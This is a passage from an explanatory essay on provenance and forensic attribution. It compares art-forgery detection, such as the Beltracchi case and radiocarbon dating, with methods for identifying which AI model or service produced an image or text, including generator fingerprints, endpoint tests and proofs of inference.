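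The third step matters because accounts differ on where the pigment was. The Art Newspaper's *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi* reports a lecture by Nicholas Eastaugh, the scientist who examined the picture in London, and places the titanium white in a painted sketch on the back. Titanium white found only on the back would be weaker evidence, since a later owner could have added it, but the 50 measurements resolve that objection. Eastaugh also said that Beltracchi had checked his pigments for titanium white, but that his analysis had failed.

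The pigment disproved only the date, because Campendonk lived until 1957 and could have used rutile white in his last years. The case against him as the painter also rests on working habits. From 1913 he preferred canvas that had been primed with a white ground before he stretched it, but this canvas was primed after stretching. In his genuine works he usually let one layer of paint dry before adding the next, while Beltracchi worked faster and blended wet colours. Habits can change, so these differences make it unlikely that Campendonk painted the picture but don't rule it out.

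### Why a matching material proves little

Examiners using X-ray fluorescence found no suspicious pigment in two other Beltracchi forgeries, one attributed to Heinrich Nauen and one in the style of Max Pechstein. Beltracchi says he had a laboratory analyse some of his paints and used them only if they suited the period. The examiners exposed the pictures by finding artificial grime under a microscope and by detecting phthalocyanine blue, a synthetic pigment from the 1930s, with Raman spectroscopy, which identifies compounds by how they scatter laser light.

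Passing a test is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose 98% of genuine Campendonks and half of all forgeries would pass a certain pigment test. A genuine picture is then only about twice as likely to pass as a forgery, a likelihood ratio of about 2. By contrast, the probability of finding an anachronistic pigment in the original paint is close to zero if the claimed date is right. *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating* (Hendriks et al., 2019) calls this kind of anachronism the most conclusive criterion so far for detecting counterfeits.

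A rare enough material can help link works to the same source. The German Archaeological Institute compared growth rings in the wooden frames behind forgeries in the styles of Pechstein, Léger, Derain and Campendonk, and found matching sequences. Four painters are very unlikely to have used wood from the same tree, so the match connects the pictures to one workshop. Identifying whose workshop it was requires other evidence.

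### Radiocarbon and the nuclear-test peak

A pigment usually gives only the earliest possible date for a picture. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment for an absolute dating of paintings* describes tree-ring and radiocarbon dating as the only two methods that give absolute dates for paintings.

Radiocarbon, or carbon-14, is a radioactive form of carbon that plants absorb from the air. Nuclear tests sharply increased the amount in the atmosphere during the 1950s and early 1960s. It peaked around 1963 and has fallen since. Linseed oil, the usual binder in oil paint, comes from flax seeds and preserves the radiocarbon level of the year the flax grew. A level well above the natural one therefore points to a crop from after the tests began. The same level can match two dates, one before the peak and one after.

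Hendriks and colleagues took two tiny samples from a painting dated 1866. Their results disagreed:

| Sample | Radiocarbon date | Does it fit 1866? |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas fibre | Late 1600s to mid-1900s | Yes |
| Binder in a paint chip of under 200 micrograms | After 1950 | No |

The forger, Robert Trotter, had put modern paint on an old canvas, so a laboratory that tested only the canvas would have found nothing wrong. Lopatka's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* explains that the canvas has a wide range of possible dates because natural carbon-14 levels varied a lot before 1950.

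Radiocarbon dating of a canvas estimates when the plants that supplied its fibres were harvested. *Bomb-pulse radiocarbon dating of modern paintings on canvas* (Brock, Eastaugh and colleagues, 2018) studied the delay between that harvest and the completion of the painting, which earlier dating had put at several years. Lopatka warns that layers of varnish or conservation work can make the result less clear. A repair from 1970 could give a genuine nineteenth-century picture a modern date, so the sample has to come from original paint. *Exposing modern forgers* (2019) adds that a suitable place to sample is hard to find and that the measurement takes many costly steps, which makes the method impractical as a routine check.

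### From camera noise to generator fingerprints

Digital photographs also carry traces of how the camera's sensor was made. Each light-sensitive element on the sensor responds slightly more or less strongly than its neighbours. These differences are invisible in a single photograph, but an examiner can remove the visible scene from many photographs taken with the same camera and average what remains. Averaging cancels out random variation and leaves the sensor's fixed pattern. The examiner then looks for that pattern in the photograph in question.

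*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers applied the averaging method used for cameras to image generators. A generator has no sensor, but its software leaves small regularities in its pictures. Many generators first create a compressed version of a picture, and a component called the decoder then expands it into pixels. The decoder uses the same learned numbers every time, so its pictures share fine textures whatever they show. Unlike a SynthID watermark, this fingerprint is unintentional, so an examiner can look for it in pictures from models that have no watermark.

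Unlike a camera's sensor pattern, which is specific to one device, an image generator's fingerprint can be the same for every copy of the generator, so a match doesn't identify the host that ran it.

### How Raw-Patch Attribution works

Raw-Patch Attribution, the method behind *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, needs only the finished picture. It works in three steps:

1. The software cuts the picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 256 of these patches. If the sides don't divide evenly, patches at the edge overlap.
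2. A small neural network gives each patch a score for every generator on its list.
3. The software averages the scores across all the patches and names the generator with the highest average.

If $f_k(p_i)$ is the score of patch $p_i$ for generator $k$, the answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_i w_i\, f_k(p_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ is smaller for patches that overlap, so that every pixel counts equally.

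Small patches, such as a piece of sky or skin, work well because they show very little of the picture's subject but still have the generator's texture. In a test with 20 generators and few training images, a network that received whole pictures was right 51.7% of the time. Networks that scored 64-pixel patches and averaged the scores reached 98.6%.

The researchers trained the full version on 750 pictures from each generator and tested it on two collections. The first contained pictures that 25 generators had made from the same captions at their default settings, and the method identified the correct generator for 98.9% of them. The second contained pictures from 27 generators that other researchers had gathered from real use, with varied sizes, subjects and settings, and accuracy was 95.0%. The best of four rival methods reached 62.0% and 57.3% respectively, even though it also received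 the prompt. In both collections, about 85% of Raw-Patch Attribution's errors were between closely related models.

To confirm that the network was using texture, the researchers added fine detail from one generator's pictures to real photographs, plain grey fields and pictures by other generators. The stronger the added detail, the more often the network attributed the image to the generator that had supplied the detail. Shuffling the detail in small blocks weakened the effect but did not remove it, so the signal is mostly a kind of grain and, unlike a camera's sensor pattern, does not depend on a fixed position in the frame. The experiment also shows that a picture can carry the fingerprint of a generator that did not make it.

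The network has no category for real photographs, so it will attribute a real photograph to one of the generators. An examiner therefore has to establish that AI made the picture before asking which model made it.

### Methods that need the suspected model

Another approach is to run the picture through a candidate model's autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the picture and a decoder restores it. An autoencoder usually reproduces its own model's pictures more faithfully than others, so a small difference between the original and restored versions is evidence that the picture came from that model.

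This approach needs the candidate's weights, but having them did not produce better results. When choosing between two models from a group of eight, Raw-Patch Attribution was right 99.5% of the time, while two methods that use the candidate's weights scored 95.1% and 70.3%. Raw-Patch Attribution took about 0.003 seconds per picture, and the other two took 0.25 and 24 seconds.

The comparison somewhat favours Raw-Patch Attribution, which was trained on 350 labelled pictures from each of the eight models. An examiner using a reconstruction-based method can test a single suspected model without listing every alternative. Such a method is useful when a developer has published a model's weights and the examiner has few sample pictures. For a closed model such as Midjourney, an examiner outside the company has to rely on sample pictures.

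Some methods need only a few samples from each generator. *Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores a few examples from each generator in a database and finds those most similar to the questioned picture in the faintest part of its pixel values. A new generator can be covered by adding examples of its pictures to the database. With ten pictures from each of nine generators, this method was 54.0% accurate and an adapted version of Raw-Patch Attribution was about 72% accurate. Both did far better than guessing (11%), but neither is accurate enough to support an accusation alone.

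### Compression, blur, resizing and cropping

Few pictures reach an examiner exactly as the generator produced them. JPEG compression, which makes files smaller by discarding detail, removes much of the fine texture that Raw-Patch Attribution uses. The researchers therefore trained another version on a mixture of clean pictures and compressed, blurred or resized copies. This version was 98.0% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 98.9% for the original. Its accuracy declined gradually under compression, blur, resizing and cropping, and was lowest under heavy blur.

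The retrained network had learned to use coarser texture. When the researchers filtered out the finer half of the detail, the original network's accuracy fell to 13.8%, while the retrained one still reached 83.3%. An examiner with a picture from a social network should therefore use a classifier trained on damaged pictures, even if another scores higher on clean files.

The researchers never applied two kinds of damage to the same picture, although someone who crops a screenshot and uploads it does exactly that. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, tested such combinations with a method called SpCon. It runs the picture through the suspected model's autoencoder twice and measures how much each pass changes it. For each of 16 bands of detail, from coarse to fine, and each of three colour channels, it calculates

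$$z = \log E_1 - \log E_2$$

where $E_1$ is the size of the first change and $E_2$ the size of the second. Damage that increases or reduces both by the same factor cancels out. SpCon then compares the resulting 48 numbers with those from pictures of known origin.

Given reference pictures from all seven candidate generators, SpCon identified the correct source for 99.8% of clean pictures, about 85% of those with one kind of damage, and 87% of those that the researchers had sent through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook.

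Several edits in a row did much more harm. A picture from the suspected model scored higher than a picture from elsewhere 98% of the time after one edit, 86% after two and 64% after three, where guessing would give 50%. Enough evidence may therefore survive a platform's own processing, but it may not survive cropping, filtering and reposting by several people. This is another reason to look for the earliest copy.

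### Generators missing from the list

The researchers ran the open-set trial of Raw-Patch Attribution five times, each time holding back a different ten of the 27 generators. They set the threshold so that the method accepted 95% of pictures from the known ones. The share of unfamiliar pictures that it rejected varied enormously:

| Generator held back | Pictures rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Google's Imagen 4 | 99% |
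| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| Juggernaut, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL | 18% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |
| OpenAI's DALL·E 3 | 3% |

Each figure comes from only one to three rounds, so small differences mean little. The low figures for Juggernaut and Midjourney 6 are consistent with the method's weakness on models related to known models. The DALL·E 3 result is more troubling, because the network attributed about 97% of that model's pictures to other generators with high confidence. A high confidence score therefore doesn't reliably show that the true generator is among the candidates.

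Once researchers have pictures from a new generator, they can add it to the network by retraining only the last layer, which takes about two minutes. After they added all ten missing generators, accuracy was 85.1% on those ten and fell from 95.8% to 93.3% on the original 17.

### Tracing a model's relatives

The resemblance between fine-tuned relatives makes it harder to tell which exact model made a picture, but it helps identify the model's family. Chen and colleagues' LineagePrint compares sets of pictures instead of single ones. It converts each picture into numbers, keeps the combinations of those numbers that best separate known generators, and averages them over the set. The known generator with the nearest average is the likely source. If none is close enough, the method treats the generator as unknown.

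Averaging helps for the same reason as in camera forensics. When the researchers compared sets of eight pictures from unseen and known generators, the unseen set looked less familiar 89% of the time, compared with 63% for single pictures. The method assumes that one generator made the whole set. When two of the eight pictures came from another generator, the rate at which known sources were wrongly classed as unknown rose to about 26%, against a target of 5%.

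Whether a derived model resembles its base model depends on how much its developer changed it. LineagePrint traced lightly modified models and mixtures of models to the right base in 551 of 576 sets of images. For models heavily adapted to a distinct style, such as anime, it succeeded in only 1 of 360. If a set doesn't match Stable Diffusion XL, the source could still be a heavily adapted version of that model.

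Models with the same design can have different fingerprints. Playground v2 has the same architecture and autoencoder as Stable Diffusion XL, but its developer trained it from scratch. Its fingerprint was about as far from the Stable Diffusion XL family as from two older Stable Diffusion families.

Changing a model's components or its image size can also change the attribution. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 used the decoder from version 2.1, LineagePrint attributed all 24 test sets to 2.1. When Stable Diffusion XL generated pictures at 512 pixels instead of its usual size, none of the sets kept their original attribution. An examiner therefore needs comparison pictures that match the questioned picture in size and, where possible, were made with the same components.

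The comparison pictures should also go through the same platform as the questioned ones, such as a messaging app. When they did, LineagePrint wrongly flagged about 2% of sets from known generators as unknown. The rate rose to 35% when the researchers used unprocessed pictures to set the threshold.

SpCon examines only the autoencoder, so it cannot separate generators that share one. To get from the family to an exact model, an examiner needs a trace from another component. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder to find the family, then tests each member's main generating network. This test adds noise to the compressed picture and measures how well each network's predictions fit it. The true source should make the smallest errors. The method was 89.1% accurate with 24 models from six families, in tests that included unknown sources. It requires the weights of every candidate,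 so it suits published models better than commercial services.

### A limit on what pixels can reveal

All these accuracy figures come from ordinary pictures or ordinary damage. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, Yao (2026) considers someone who edits a picture to make it appear to come from a different source. A verifier is any program that scores a picture from 0 to 1 on how well it fits a claimed source. A useful verifier gives genuine pictures from that source a higher average score than edited imitations.

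Yao proved that the largest difference any verifier can guarantee equals the distance between the true pictures and the closest imitation that the permitted edits can produce. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of true pictures, $\mathcal{Q}$ all the distributions that someone can reach by editing pictures from another source, and $f$ the verifier. Then

$$\max_f \left( \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[f] \right) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

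where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score and $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Suppose that pictures can have only two textures, smooth or grainy. The claimed generator's pictures are smooth 80% of the time and grainy 20% of the time. Edits to another generator's pictures can make at most 50% of them smooth. The closest imitation is therefore (0.5, 0.5), and its distance from (0.8, 0.2) is

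$$\frac{1}{2}\left(|0.8-0.5| + |0.2-0.5|\right) = 0.3$$

The best verifier accepts every smooth picture and rejects every grainy one. It therefore accepts the 80% of true pictures and the 50% of imitations that are smooth, a difference of 0.3. A larger neural network or more training data could not improve on this, because there is nothing to measure except whether a picture is smooth or grainy. If better edits made 80% of the imitations smooth, the difference would be zero.

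The distance depends on which edits are possible. It may be large if someone can only compress a picture, and it is zero if they can reproduce the claimed source's whole distribution. Yao does not estimate it for real generators, so the theorem gives no reason to dismiss Raw-Patch Attribution's results on ordinary pictures. But the theorem does mean that those results, which include no tests against a determined forger, can't show how the method would perform against one. The limit applies only to evidence from pixels, so a signed file or a provider's log can still distinguish two pictures that no pixel-based verifier could.

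Yao also tested verifiers built on CLIP, a public model that converts pictures into lists of numbers. The publicly accessible versions gave deliberately altered pictures higher average scores for the false source than they gave genuine pictures from that source, and further training did not fix this. Verifiers that returned only "yes", "no" or no decision were harder to fool, though the tests did not prove them secure. The experiments used local programs designed to resemble public services and included no commercial detector.

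Art examiners face a similar problem when they publish their methods. Beltracchi told *Die Zeit* that, having read all the scientific reports, he could now paint pictures that nobody would expose. Blumenroth and colleagues acknowledge that forgers can learn from such reports but still want more public data on genuine works. The lack of such data helped Beltracchi's pictures escape detection, and each detail added about an artist's materials is one more that a forger has to get right. For AI images, a sensible compromise would be to publish reference pictures and error rates while limiting how often anyone can query the detector.

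## Testing the model suspected of producing the output

Once records or style point to a particular model or service, the examiner can experiment on it. Art historians can rarely do this, because the painter is usually dead. One exception was Han van Meegeren, who painted a new "Vermeer" in front of witnesses after his arrest in 1945 to prove that he was a forger. This showed that he could fake a Vermeer, but investigators still needed other evidence, such as synthetic resin in the paint, to connect him with the pictures he had already sold.

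Most tests of an AI model show only what the model does when the examiner runs it, so the examiner still has to connect that result with the questioned output.

### Identifying the model behind a service

A company's chatbot may run on a model that the company doesn't name. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, identified such models by sending them eight chosen queries. A useful query gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever instructions its operator has given it. Examples include a sentence that mixes several languages, a harmful request that most models refuse in their own set phrases, and the question "Who created you?"

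The software converts the eight queries and answers into lists of numbers, which a small neural network uses to match the answers to a model. The researchers trained the network on simulated applications with many instructions and settings, then tested it on instructions and settings left out of the training.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Closed set of 42 model versions | 95.3% |
| Database search, model used in training | 91% |
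| Database search, model added later without retraining | 81% |
| Recognising whether a model is in the database at all | 82% |

The closed-set version did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model. All 42 model versions date from 2024 or earlier, so an examiner would need to collect new reference answers for current models.

An operator who recognises the queries can interfere with the test. When simulated applications detected two of the most revealing kinds of query and sent back another model's answers, the test's accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other kinds of query largely restored it.

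### Fingerprints from single words

Ordinary questions are harder for an operator to recognise as tests. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Asked in English for a number up to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

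The full set had ten tasks in four languages, which makes 40 combinations. Bruckner asked each question 30 times, or 15 times for expensive models, and recorded how often each answer appeared. The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions $P$ and $Q$, averaged over the questions:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

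Here $M$ is the average of the two distributions. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is 0.31.

To check whether a service runs the model it advertises, the examiner compares its answers with those from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service, and accepts the claim if the distance between them is below a threshold. With all 40 combinations, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, it was 10.6%. A service is therefore about 13 times as likely to pass the full test if it runs the advertised model as if it runs another model from the collection. The ratio would probably be lower for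 a close relative of the advertised model.

The study cost $34.44, so an examiner can afford to repeat the test often. But the 7.3% comes from comparing two halves of the same model's answers. The test was less accurate when the reference answers came from a different host of the same model. Ten of 34 pairs of hosts running the same model differed more than some pairs of unrelated models do. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before answering, because the reasoning can change which word the model outputs.

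### Does the endpoint serve the claimed model?

An endpoint is the address to which software sends requests for a model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether an endpoint's answers follow the same distribution as those of the genuine model. From each source, they collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, then counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the sources may differ. They then shuffled the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

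In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. In summer 2024 the researchers ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked unofficial resellers of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

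A provider may cause a difference without substituting a model, by changing the instructions or turning off reasoning, as its contract may allow. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested honest coding services that ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Three published tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, rejected every service that had switched reasoning off. Collecting more answers makes this error more likely, because the tests detect the harmless difference more reliably with a larger sample.

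*CertClaim* compares the service with every permitted configuration and rejects the claim only if none explains all the evidence. With the researchers' own measurements, this reduced false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. The method depends on someone listing the permitted configurations beforehand. Classifiers that work on stored answers have a similar weakness. The one in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* recognised none of 120 Grok answers collected by a different method with web search on.

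A provider may also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) uses questions with a fixed set of answers to estimate which model was substituted and its share of the traffic. An accurate estimate that 10% of requests went to the substitute would still not show whether it produced a particular answer.

### What the service ran at the time

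An endpoint test shows only how the endpoint behaved when the examiner ran it. If a defamatory article appeared in March and the test took place in June, the operator may have changed models in between, perhaps because the article attracted attention. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing their checks in one period does not establish how an endpoint will behave later. Four of the 17 resellers they identified had closed before publication, so nobody can test those services any more.

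Older measurements can help connect the current model with the earlier output. Bruckner published every response with its time and the name of the host, so those responses could help show what an endpoint was serving in July 2026. Without such measurements, the examiner needs invoices, logs or a dated configuration file.

It also helps to test on several days and to choose the threshold before seeing the results, as *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) recommends. An examiner who adjusts the threshold afterwards can make almost any suspected model pass or fail.

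### Why the same prompt gives different text

The examiner may also try to make the suspected model produce the questioned text again. This requires the prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, any earlier conversation and any search results, since each affects how likely the model is to produce that text.

The first obstacle is the random draw of each token. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Many systems draw a token by adding a random number $g_i$ to each token's score $z_i$ and choosing the highest total:

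$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

$T$ is the temperature. Fixing the seed fixes every $g_i$, so the same scores always give the same token.

The scores themselves can still vary slightly because computers round sums. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers for each score, and the order can depend on how many users' requests it is processing together. Willison quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, as saying that changing load is the main reason nearly all services give inconsistent results.

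If "grey" scores 3.10 and "overcast" 3.09, a tiny change in either score can reverse their order. Every later token then follows a different word, so the texts diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token. In *BlockLock* (2026), repeated runs of a small Gemma model always agreed when the processors handled one request at a time, but only 21.8% of pairs of runs agreed when they handled eight at once.

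A different type of processor can also change the order of the sums. Engineers can remove these differences by fixing the order, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), operators mostly fix the order only for debugging and verification, so the service that produced the questioned text probably did not.

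### When a close reproduction is strong evidence

Checking the text one token at a time works better than generating the whole text again. Karvonen and colleagues give the model the prompt and the questioned text, and at each position calculate which token it would have drawn with the recorded seed. A mismatch at one token doesn't affect the next check, because each calculation uses the preceding tokens from the questioned text. When the model, settings and seed were right, over 98% of tokens matched, even across different types of processor.

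However, slightly wrong configurations often matched on more than 95% of tokens. A 96% match is therefore poor evidence that the configuration is exactly right, although differences accumulate over a long text. The method could reliably detect a version of the model with heavily quantized weights from about 300 tokens.

The examiner also has to find out how often other models would produce the same text. Suppose the suspected model returns a two-line refusal of an invitation in 60 of 100 attempts, and another model returns exactly the same refusal in 20 of 100, so the likelihood ratio is only 3. If the text is a 900-word story with invented names, and the suspected model reproduces it almost word for word while every other model tested writes a different story, the evidence is very strong. The other models must receive the same prompt, because a prompt that contains most of the story would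 lead any competent model to repeat it.

Famous texts need similar care. Several models can recite the same well-known poem, so a perfect recitation hardly distinguishes them.

### Scoring a text under known weights

Usually nobody has recorded the seed. An examiner who has the model's weights can still calculate how probable the text was, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens or, more conveniently, adding their logarithms:

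$$\log P(x \mid c) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

The prompt is $c$, and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Small differences in token probability compound over a text. If model A gives each token a probability 5% higher than model B does, a 200-token text is about 17,000 times as probable under A.

Errors add up just as quickly when the examiner doesn't know the prompt. Suppose it asked for a letter to a Mrs Kowalczyk. Given the prompt, both models might assign her name a probability of 90%. Without it, A might assign the name one chance in 100,000 and B one in a million, so the name would favour A by a factor of ten even though it came from the prompt. A hidden instruction to write formally would affect nearly every word. The examiner can score the text with several plausible prompts and report how much the ratio varies, and should test the procedure on texts of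 known origin with their prompts removed.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with unknown settings when the user's prompts are known and there are many answers. It first calculates how much more surprising each answer is than the model's own probabilities predict:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

A token's surprise $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of its probability, $H_t$ is the expected surprise at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprise. If a 100-token answer has an average surprise of 2.3, the average expected under the model is 2.0, and the variance is 2.25 per token, then $z = 30/15 = 2$.

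Honest changes to temperature or hidden instructions tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. The method therefore finds the temperature that best centres the batch's scores on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. With 200 answers, it wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest endpoints. When a different model had written 10% of the answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one of the other settings, where the endpoints used their default sampling, it almost never detected when 10% of the answers came from a deployment of the previous Qwen release, even with 400 answers. An examiner with a single text has no batch from which to estimate the shift.

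Someone can also manipulate the average score. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized Llama model until its texts were, on average, exactly as probable under the original weights as the original model's own texts. Detection by probability alone then fell nearly to chance, but the check with a known seed still worked. For closed models such as GPT or Claude, only the developer, or anyone it gives access to, can calculate these probabilities in full.

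### Proof made at the time of generation

The seventeenth-century painter Claude Lorrain kept a book of drawings that recorded his paintings, partly to protect himself from imitators. Providers could likewise create evidence while a model is running, so that an examiner would not have to reconstruct later how the output was produced. There are three main approaches.

To allow recomputation, the provider saves a compressed sample of the model's internal values for each response. A verifier who has the model's weights then runs the text through the model again and compares the values. Karvonen and colleagues needed to save well under one byte per token in easy cases and about seven in a harder one. The second run is more efficient than the first because the model can process all the tokens at once. However, the check proves only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. A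 dishonest provider could run a text that a person wrote through the model and save correct values for it.

**Secure hardware.** A special chip records which program and weights it has loaded in a signed receipt, which anyone can check with the chip maker's public key. This avoids the heavy computation that a mathematical proof requires. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the method works only on certain processors and requires the verifier to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. If the provider signs a receipt without such hardware, the verifier has to trust the party under suspicion.

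**Cryptographic proof.** The provider publishes a hash-like commitment to the model's weights and later produces a proof that those weights generated the response. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the whole calculation.

These proofs used to be far too slow for ordinary use, but they now take much less computing. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved all the calculations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. The proof still took more than 40 times as long as the model's own calculation. It is about 135 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. It covers every generated token and the random draws, whose seed the provider can't choose freely.

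The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding differences would break it. On a standard test, this version's top-ranked next token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, which makes them unsuitable for closed models. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, hides the weights and produces proofs of about 19 MB, but does not check the random draws.

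Song tries to prove a service's normal calculations, including those involving hidden instructions and hidden reasoning, by checking a random sample of them. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. A proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds, so the method is not ready for everyday use with large models.

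| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Saved internal values | The claimed weights processed this text | Whether the model chose the words |
| Hardware receipt | An approved program ran on a genuine chip | Whether the chip and its maker's keys are secure |
| *Sable* | The committed weights generated these tokens from this prompt | Whether the ordinary version of the model would have done the same |
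| *FlashProve-Next* | Most of the calculation followed the committed configuration | Smaller deviations, the truth of search results, and work by other models |

All these methods cover only the model's calculation. Even a perfect proof, like a match in a provider's stored outputs, shows only that the model output the words, not that it composed them. It also doesn't cover changes a person made afterwards. The proof has to be planned in advance, and for an output that an ordinary service produced last year, the necessary values, receipts or commitments probably don't exist.

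### Why a model's own answer is not testimony

The simplest test is to ask the model "Which model are you?" The answer is unreliable because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. Pasquini and colleagues found these mistakes among models from 2024 and earlier:

| Model | Name or developer it gave |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, from Microsoft | GPT-4 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | ChatGPT |
| SOLAR 10.7B | GPT-3 |
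| Qwen2 7B, from Alibaba | DeepMind |

When a model misidentifies itself, the usual cause is training on text written by other models, often OpenAI's. An operator can also put a false name in the hidden instructions. Even models that gave the right family seldom gave the right version, and only one of the 42 gave it exactly.

A model's wrong answer about its own identity can still help to identify it if the examiner treats the answer as a fingerprint. Phi-3-mini answered "GPT-4", while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi", so the mistake helped distinguish the two. Among questions of this type, "Who created you?" produced the most consistent answers because hidden instructions affected them less.

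Asking the model "Did you write this?" is less useful. Generating a text does not change a model's weights, so a new conversation contains no trace of the earlier one unless the surrounding software supplies it. Some services let a model search the user's past chats, but not other people's. If such a search finds the questioned text, the examiner should read the stored chat directly, because that chat is the evidence.

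Artists are not always reliable witnesses either. Giorgio de Chirico denounced some of his own early paintings as fakes. But because he had painted them, a court could question him about the circumstances and compare his answers with other evidence. A model without access to records can only judge whether the text looks like something it might write, and the wording of the question may influence its answer.

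An examiner who wants to use the suspected model's judgment about whether it produced a text should treat the model as a style classifier and first measure its false positive rate on texts of known origin.

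## Attributing edited and jointly made work

Most of the tests described so far look for a single source, but people edit what models write, models polish what people write, and one model may rewrite another's draft. Art historians have the same difficulty with workshop paintings, where a master and several assistants could work on one picture.

### Rubens, Rembrandt and their assistants

Peter Paul Rubens usually did the first and last stages of a large picture himself. According to RKD's *Dulwich Picture Gallery II*, he drew the design, painted a small oil sketch to show the customer, and worked out the figures in drawings from life models. His assistants then painted the full-size picture, and he examined and corrected their work.

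Otto Sperling, a student who visited the workshop, described a hall of young painters filling in colour on pictures that Rubens had sketched in chalk. Rubens added the finishing strokes, and everything passed as his work. *The Hands of Rubens* (Büttner, 2017) gives reason to doubt that this was the daily routine, but contracts and letters confirm that Rubens divided the labour and didn't hide it from his customers. A contract of 1620 for the Jesuit church in Antwerp required him only to design the paintings, which Anthony van Dyck and other pupils could carry out. In 1622 he agreed to paint all the human figures in the Medici Gallery himself. He told one correspondent that a picture entirely by his own hand would be worth twice as much as one by his pupils.

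Such documents matter because examiners often can't tell from the paint who painted which part. The assistants had learned to paint like Rubens, and some have no known paintings to compare. For example, scholars know of no painting by Willem Panneels, who managed the workshop while Rubens was in England.

Experts can even mistake a workshop copy for the original. Dresden has two versions of Rubens's *Drunken Hercules*, one on panel and one on canvas. Until the early twentieth century, experts preferred the canvas, which has a more even finish, and took the panel for a copy by Jacob Jordaens. In 1924 the panel went to the former Saxon royal family as part of a settlement. Two years later an art historian argued that it was the original, and the museum had to give the family five other paintings to get it back. Scholars now regard the panel's mixture of thin, open areas and densely painted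 ones as typical of Rubens, and the canvas's even finish as a sign of the workshop.

Rembrandt's pupils seem to have painted whole pictures in his manner more often than they worked on one with him, which is why the Rembrandt Research Project had so much trouble with their work. One exception, a *Sacrifice of Isaac* in Munich, has an unusually plain record of who did what, a Dutch inscription meaning "Rembrandt altered and overpainted, 1636".

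### What the auction terms grade

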